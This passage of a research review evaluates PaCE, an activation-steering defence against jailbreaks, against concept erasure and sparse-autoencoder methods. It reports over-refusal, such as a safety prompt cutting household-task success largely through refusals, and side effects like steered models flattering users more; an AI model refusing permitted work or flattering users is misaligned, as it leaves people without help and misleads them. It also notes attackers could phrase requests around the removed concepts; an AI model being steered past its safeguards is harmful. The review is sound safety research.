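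Most of PaCE's lead comes from removing more concepts. Going from 10 to 50 concepts adds 11.4 points, the largest step in the table. The choice of concepts seems to matter too, since removing GPT-4's top 10 worked slightly better than removing 27 related words such as "murder" and "cruelty".

Luo and colleagues didn't test whether the older methods would also improve if they removed 50 concepts, reasoning that removing so many without a decomposition would move the activation far from where it started and degrade the model's language. This is convincing for vector addition if one subtracts all 50 directions at full strength, because related directions overlap and the subtractions add up. However, one could use a smaller coefficient.

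The reason is weaker for orthogonal projection. Projecting out all 50 directions together removes their overlap only once and affects at most 50 of the 4,096 dimensions. Luo and colleagues' proof that projection is a special case of PaCE covers this operation. The projection might still damage the model, since activations could have much of their length in those 50 dimensions, but that is easy to measure. Without this baseline, nobody can tell how much of PaCE's advantage comes from decomposing activations and how much from using a longer list of concepts.

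The first row of the table raises a more basic doubt about where the improvement comes from. Removing "disgust" with a dictionary of six emotions gave a score of 50.2, while the unmodified model averages 15.0. If the two numbers are comparable, more than half of PaCE's total improvement was there before the large dictionary, the concept "harmful" or GPT-4's scores were added. Disgust may overlap with harm, or the selection of failed prompts may have produced some of the gain. But jailbreaks may also be fragile, so that many disturbances of the activations break them.

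Luo and colleagues don't report the natural control, which is to subtract random vectors of the same length as PaCE's edits in the same layers. If random vectors also scored around 50, the part of PaCE's result left to explain would shrink from about 57 points to 22.

The evidence that sparsity helps is also thin. Varying τ, the balance between the two penalties, gave these safety scores:

| τ | 0 (squares only) | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.95 (PaCE) | 1 (absolute values only) |
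|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 68.9 | 65.4 | 71.6 | 72.0 | 66.5 |

When the penalty uses only squared weights, nearly every atom gets some weight, yet this version scores just 3.1 points below PaCE and beats the purely sparse version. The scores also fall, rise and fall again as τ grows, which looks more like noise than a trend. Luo and colleagues give no error bars, so it isn't clear that the mixed penalty is better than either extreme.

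The PaCE paper also tests orthogonal matching pursuit, a greedy solver that repeatedly adds the atom most aligned with the residual and refits the weights until it has selected k atoms.

| Solver | Seconds per decomposition | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, k = 50 | 0.045 | 63.1 |
| Greedy, k = 100 | 0.182 | 64.4 |
| Greedy, k = 150 | 0.381 | 66.9 |
| Greedy, k = 200 | 0.749 | 70.8 |
| Elastic net | 0.411 | 72.0 |

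The greedy solver is much faster than the elastic net with 50 atoms but loses this advantage by 150, and with 200 it is slower and slightly less safe. Safety rises with the number of atoms, which fits the idea that PaCE works by removing a lot. A very sparse decomposition gives weight to fewer of the marked concepts, so it removes less.

Safety on the 13B model also rose with the size of the dictionary, while fluency barely changed. Luo and colleagues chose 10,000 atoms because the gain from 9,000 to 10,000 was small. One small gain is weak evidence that safety had leveled off, and they had directions for another 30,000 words available.

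### Missing tests, code and replication

Luo and colleagues didn't measure how often a model using PaCE refuses harmless requests, a common side effect of safety measures. MMLU is only a rough substitute, because its questions rarely sound dangerous. A better test would use harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a process on a computer. Such questions would also test their argument about "killing time". They also didn't test attacks designed against PaCE. SafeEdit's prompts predate it, and an attacker who knew which 50 concepts it removes might be able to phrase a request around them.

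All the results come from two sizes of Llama 2, and later models differ from it in both training and safety behaviour. Luo and colleagues wrote in the paper that they would release the code soon, and their repository's description mentions an implementation, but there is no sign that they have released one. Without the code, it is harder for others to test PaCE on later models. Nobody appears to have published an independent replication.

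The closest thing to one is a method for robots. *SAFE-Dict* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also builds a dictionary of named concepts from generated sentences, decomposes activations with an elastic net and keeps the residual. The models it tests take images and instructions and produce actions. On one of them, OpenVLA, the share of dangerous instructions that succeeded fell from 84.7% to 7.8%, while success on ordinary tasks fell from 78.6% to 75.8%.

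Unlike PaCE, Wen and colleagues intervene only when the total weight on harmful concepts passes a threshold, and they shrink the eight riskiest concepts by 60% instead of deleting 50. The edit should therefore rarely affect harmless instructions, which may be why performance on ordinary tasks fell so little. Their gains levelled off at 128 concepts, far fewer than PaCE uses, though a household robot has fewer ways to cause harm than a chatbot.

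They also show why refusals need measuring. In a test of household tasks with another model, a safety prompt cut task success from 66.5% to 29.8%, largely because the model refused tasks, while their method kept it at 59.2%. This is encouraging for the general approach. But their main experiments compare the method with prompting and other defences, not with a plain projection of the same concepts or with random directions, so they also leave unclear what the decomposition contributes.

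## How PaCE compares with concept erasure, learned dictionaries and later steering methods

Luo and colleagues compared PaCE with only one erasure method, orthogonal projection, which wasn't the strongest available. LEACE, which comes with a mathematical guarantee, had appeared a year earlier.

### Erasing a concept across a dataset

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) describes least-squares concept erasure, a method for editing activations so that no linear classifier can predict a concept's label from them better than by always giving the same answer. This property is called linear guardedness. Researchers fit the method on labelled activations, such as those from biographies marked as describing a man or a woman.

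They proved that this holds exactly when the average activation is the same for every label. The proof that equal averages are sufficient is short. Under any convex loss, a linear classifier's loss on the individual activations is at least as high as its loss would be if each activation were replaced by its class average. If those averages are equal, the classifier can't use them to tell the classes apart.

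Many edits make the averages equal, including one that sets every activation to zero. LEACE is the linear edit (plus a constant) that changes the activations least, measured by mean squared distance. For a yes-or-no concept, and an invertible covariance matrix Σ, the formula simplifies to

z → z − [δᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)] δ

where δ is the difference between the two class averages and μ is the overall average. LEACE therefore moves each activation along one direction, as the three operations in the red-apple example do, and the bracket sets the distance. In general it is an oblique projection.

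Suppose the amounts of red and apple vary independently across a dataset, the average amount of red is 2, and the label depends only on red. Then δ points along red, and LEACE sets the amount of red in every activation to 2, so both 5 red + 3 apple and 3 apple become 2 red + 3 apple. PaCE aims to leave no red at all. LEACE finds the amount of red correctly without a direction for apple, because the covariance matrix supplies the information that PaCE needs a dictionary to get.

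LEACE makes a concept linearly unreadable across a dataset, whereas PaCE lowers the concept's estimated share in one activation and doesn't guarantee that a classifier can no longer detect it. Even a perfect deletion of red could leave red readable. If activations for red things contain 3 units of apple on average and other activations contain 1, a classifier can still predict red from the amount of apple. LEACE removes this clue too, but loses information about apples. For a chatbot that should still be able to discuss apples, losing that information may be worse than leaving red readable.

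The guarantee also holds only for the data used to fit LEACE, and jailbreaks may look quite different. It covers only linear classifiers, while the later layers of a model are non-linear, so *LEACE* applies the edit at every layer in turn. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still rank examples better than chance when the groups have equal averages. For example, if one group scores −1, −1 and 2 and the other scores all zeros, both average zero, but two of the first group's three scores are below all of the second group's.

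Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Concentration for Faithful Representation Intervention*, showed that one can erase harmful concepts without hurting benign uses in linear settings, but not in the general non-linear case. They instead train the model to identify unsafe concepts explicitly before it decides how to respond, which loses PaCE's advantage of leaving the weights unchanged. They study interventions on activations in general, so their result applies to PaCE only by analogy.

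### Keeping what the task needs

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduces SPLICE, which addresses the loss of information about apples. SPLICE keeps LEACE's guarantee and also requires the covariance between the activations and a task label to stay exactly the same. Among the edits that meet both conditions, it changes the activations least. In two dimensions, it amounts to the oblique projection in the red-apple example, with directions estimated from the concept and task labels. It has no solution if both labels vary with the activations along the same direction, since no edit can both remove and keep that direction.

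An unregularised linear classifier retrained after the edit makes the same predictions with LEACE as with SPLICE, because both remove the same direction. The choice between them matters when the rest of the model stays frozen, as it does with PaCE.

Holstege and colleagues tested this on sentences about professions, such as "the plumber wanted that". Each profession had a stereotype score (high for "plumber", low for "nurse") and a factual score (high for "waiter", low for "waitress"). They edited the last layer to remove the stereotype and keep the fact, then measured how each score affected the odds that the model continued with "he" instead of "she". For each score, the table gives the factor by which one extra unit multiplied those odds. A factor of 1 means no effect.

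| Edit | Llama 2 7B: stereotype / fact | Llama 2 13B: stereotype / fact | Llama 3 8B: stereotype / fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.59 / 15.71 | 3.84 / 20.2 | 3.98 / 19.02 |
| LEACE | 0.85 / 12.14 | 0.88 / 16.32 | 0.88 / 7.68 |
| SPLICE | 0.79 / 24.27 | 0.81 / 33.24 | 0.82 / 13.43 |

Both methods removed the stereotype effect and slightly overshot. SPLICE kept much more of the factual effect than LEACE. Holstege and colleagues describe that effect as increased or preserved, but it fell from 19.02 to 13.43 on Llama 3 and grew by more than half on the two Llama 2 models. Preserving a covariance evidently does not ensure that the model uses it in the same way.

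SPLICE would be hard to use in place of PaCE because it needs labels for whatever one wants to keep, and for a chatbot that list would be long. Holstege and colleagues also report that SPLICE sometimes fails in middle layers, which PaCE edits. LEACE would have been a practical baseline, though, because PaCE's scenarios could have supplied the labels for "harmful".

### Atoms learned from activations

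PaCE's atoms have names from the start, but they were not fitted to reconstruct activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), by contrast, is a small network that learns its atoms from a large sample of activations. Its encoder multiplies an activation by a matrix, adds a constant to each result and sets negative or small results to zero. The remaining numbers are the atoms' weights, and training favours close reconstructions that use few atoms. The atoms fit the activations well, but a person or, more often, another language model must then interpret each one.

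In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested whether such atoms are useful for detecting and steering concepts in two Gemma 2 models. They took 500 concepts per setting from published lists of SAE labels. A detection score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For steering, a language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept, followed the instruction and stayed fluent.

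| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE atom, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE atom, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Principal component of differences | 0.712 | 0.127 |

Bad labels explain most of the SAEs' weakness at detection, since choosing the atom with labelled examples raised the score from 0.695 to 0.917. Steering didn't improve, so its weakness must have another cause. A direction that Wu and colleagues trained for both tasks scored 0.543 on steering, still well behind prompting.

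The method in the last row matters most for PaCE because it is nearly how PaCE computes its directions. It scored lower than a plain difference of averages on both tests. However, Wu and colleagues paired activations at random, while PaCE always subtracts another word's activation from the concept's. They also measured how well a method inserts a concept into ordinary answers. Prompting may do much worse when an attacker controls the prompt, so its lead here is weak evidence about jailbreaks.

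### How the weights depend on the solver

An SAE computes its weights in one pass, whereas PaCE solves an optimisation problem for each activation. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, measured the difference on synthetic activations with known atoms and weights. They trained SAEs, kept the learned atoms, and solved for new weights one activation at a time. With about 3,000 atoms, the correlation with the true weights rose from 0.83 to 0.98 for a standard SAE. With about 12,000 atoms, the correlation rose only from 0.16 to 0.17, because the SAE had mostly learned the wrong atoms.

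This supports PaCE's choice of solver, but only if its word directions are close to the directions the model uses, because otherwise a better solver makes almost no difference. The true atoms in this experiment were also random and nearly perpendicular, which makes the problem easier than decomposing an activation into directions for English words.

One-pass encoders handle correlated atoms especially poorly. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, trained several SAEs on images of handwritten digits and found that the usual designs favour nearly perpendicular atoms. Their alternative uses matching pursuit, a version of the PaCE paper's greedy solver that doesn't refit the weights. This alternative learned a more correlated dictionary, but the atoms it chose for each image were less correlated with one another.

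But matching pursuit wouldn't fix the cherry example. It would start with 4.48 cherry, the best single fit, and then add only 0.22 red, even less than PaCE's elastic net gives.

Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, found that SAEs fail to decompose steering vectors properly for two reasons. They gave an SAE a steering vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) from a small Gemma 2 model. Four of the five atoms that responded most strongly were also among the top five for a vector of zeros. Steering vectors are much shorter than activations, so the encoder's built-in constants outweighed the input. Lengthening the vector didn't help, because the constants are there to offset components that all activations share, and subtracting one activation from another removes those components.

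The second reason is that SAE weights can't be negative. Of the atoms active on the examples used to build the vector, 51.2% were more active on the examples without the behaviour, so their weights in the vector should be negative. The SAE gave such atoms a weight of zero and sometimes activated an unrelated atom pointing roughly the opposite way.

PaCE avoids both problems because it decomposes the activations themselves and allows negative weights. But it deletes marked concepts regardless of the sign of their weights, which could matter in practice if negative weights often carry meaning.

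### Two successors from the same group

*Concept Lancet* (Luo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) applies PaCE's decomposition to image editing with diffusion models, which generate a picture by removing noise step by step. To change a cat into a dog, the method decomposes the model's representation of the text or of the noise, replaces the "cat" atom with a "dog" atom of the same weight, and keeps the residual. The full collection has 5,078 concepts, but a model that reads images and text selects only those relevant to each edit. This avoids much of the redundancy in PaCE's dictionary of 10,000 words.

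The main comparison is with vector addition in two existing image-editing systems, where the benefit of decomposition was mostly in reducing unwanted changes to the image's structure. These fell from 53.0 to 15.9 in P2P-Zero (lower is better), and from 27.2 to 16.2 or 14.0 in InfEdit, depending on the representation edited. The match between the edited region and the requested concept improved by less than half a point in each case, such as from 20.8 to 21.1 in P2P-Zero.

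This tests decomposition better in one respect than the jailbreak experiments with PaCE, because here both methods edit the same concept. A weaker edit would also preserve more of the image, but it should have matched the requested concept less well. The evidence is still limited to images and small dictionaries, and *Concept Lancet* does not compare its method with orthogonal projection.

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Dictionary-Aligned Concept Control for Safeguarding Multimodal LLMs*, using models that take both images and text. They built a dictionary of 15,661 concepts from WordNet, a database of English words, and found captioned photographs for each concept. Each concept's direction is a difference of averages, whereas PaCE uses a principal component.

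Their first method, MOP, is PaCE with this new dictionary. The second method, DACO, trains an SAE starting from the directions. It then marks learned atoms as undesirable if they lie close to the average of the most undesirable concepts, and marks desirable atoms in the same way. When the model runs, DACO subtracts the undesirable atoms' contributions and adds a fixed amount of each desirable atom.

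The table shows safety scores (%) on JailBreakV, a collection of jailbreaks, followed by accuracy (%) on MMMU, an exam with questions about images. The safety model Qwen3Guard assigned the safety scores.

| Method | Qwen2.5-VL 7B: safety / MMMU | LLaVA 1.6 7B: safety / MMMU | InternVL3.5 8B: safety / MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 54.3 / 54.6 | 20.3 / 34.6 | 64.9 / 66.3 |
| Prompting | 62.2 / 51.6 | 31.0 / 32.8 | 75.5 / 62.9 |
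| Vector addition | 67.5 / 44.1 | 55.9 / 29.2 | 84.7 / 53.2 |
| MOP | 75.2 / 49.6 | 69.0 / 32.6 | 92.6 / 59.5 |
| DACO | 84.1 / 52.1 | 80.3 / 33.1 | 97.0 / 62.0 |

MOP was safer than vector addition on all three models here, and in ten of the twelve comparisons across two benchmarks and two judges. It also preserved more of the models' ability on MMMU. In this experiment, vector addition removed a set of undesirable concepts, not just "harmful", so the gap is less likely than in the PaCE paper to come from MOP having a longer list of concepts to remove. This is probably the best evidence so far that the decomposition itself helps.

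This comparison isn't conclusive, because vector addition also added desirable concepts and MOP didn't. Luo, Yang and colleagues describe orthogonal projection as a common method but don't test it, and it is the most important baseline still missing. The comparison also shares its first author with the PaCE paper, so it isn't an independent replication.

The experiments fill one gap by measuring refusals of harmless requests. The unmodified Qwen model refused 9% of them, compared with 12% under MOP, 11% under DACO, 18% under vector addition and 22% under prompting. At least on this benchmark, PaCE-style decomposition doesn't seem to make a model much more likely to refuse.

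DACO beat MOP in all twelve safety comparisons. On Qwen, it kept most of its advantage when its SAE started from random values instead of named concepts. That version scored 82.2 on JailBreakV, against 84.1 for full DACO and 75.2 for MOP. The advantage it kept could come from the learned atoms or from adding desirable atoms, which MOP doesn't do. The type of SAE also matters, since an older design with a random start scored 73.6, slightly below MOP.

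DACO is also faster than MOP. It increased the time per token by 15%, compared with 49% for MOP and 11% for vector addition. Most of the difference between DACO and MOP comes from the elastic net, which took 0.077 seconds per token, while the SAE's encoder took 0.002.

### Side effects and coherence

Steering can have important side effects that don't show up in exam scores such as MMMU. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) steered three models with five methods to change refusal, hallucination or bias, and measured the behaviours they hadn't targeted. Reasoning scores changed by less than 2% on average. Social behaviours, such as flattering the user or prolonging a conversation, got worse by up to 76%. Reducing hallucination shifted political answers by as much as 25% to the right in one model and 28% to the left in another.

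PaCE wasn't among the five methods, so these numbers apply to it only by analogy. The refusal experiments also removed refusals, the opposite of PaCE's purpose. But the contrast between reasoning and social behaviour makes PaCE's small loss on MMLU less reassuring. A model could keep nearly all its exam knowledge and still flatter users more after PaCE removes 50 concepts related to hallucination, and nobody has reported testing for this.

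Siu and colleagues also tried steering only when a prompt resembled those the edit was meant for. This usually caused fewer side effects than choosing settings purely for their effect, without making the steering less effective. It worked poorly for bias because the prompts about bias were too similar to ordinary ones.

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, made the same decision for each token. They gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 model system prompts (standing instructions) that told it to be dishonest or dismissive, then tried to restore good behaviour. One method added a fixed vector at every token. Two adaptive methods changed activations only at tokens where they fell on the wrong side of a learned threshold. One moved them to a set value along the direction, and the other reflected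 them across the threshold.

All three restored much of the honesty and compassion in single answers, but the fixed vector hurt general ability more and caused the most repetition in long conversations. When the aim was compassion, its answers also became less coherent over ten turns, while those of the adaptive methods stayed coherent. Adaptive steering hurt Llama's general ability in one case, when it moved tokens to a set level of honesty, because activations from neutral prompts also fell near or below the threshold.

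PaCE subtracts the same vector throughout an answer. The results of Herbster and colleagues suggest that this may make the model repeat itself in long conversations, which PaCE's tests of single answers wouldn't have revealed. Decomposing the activation again at every token might reduce that risk. With PaCE's elastic net, this would require solving hundreds of optimisation problems per layer for one answer, but DACO's timings suggest that an SAE encoder could do the decomposition quickly.
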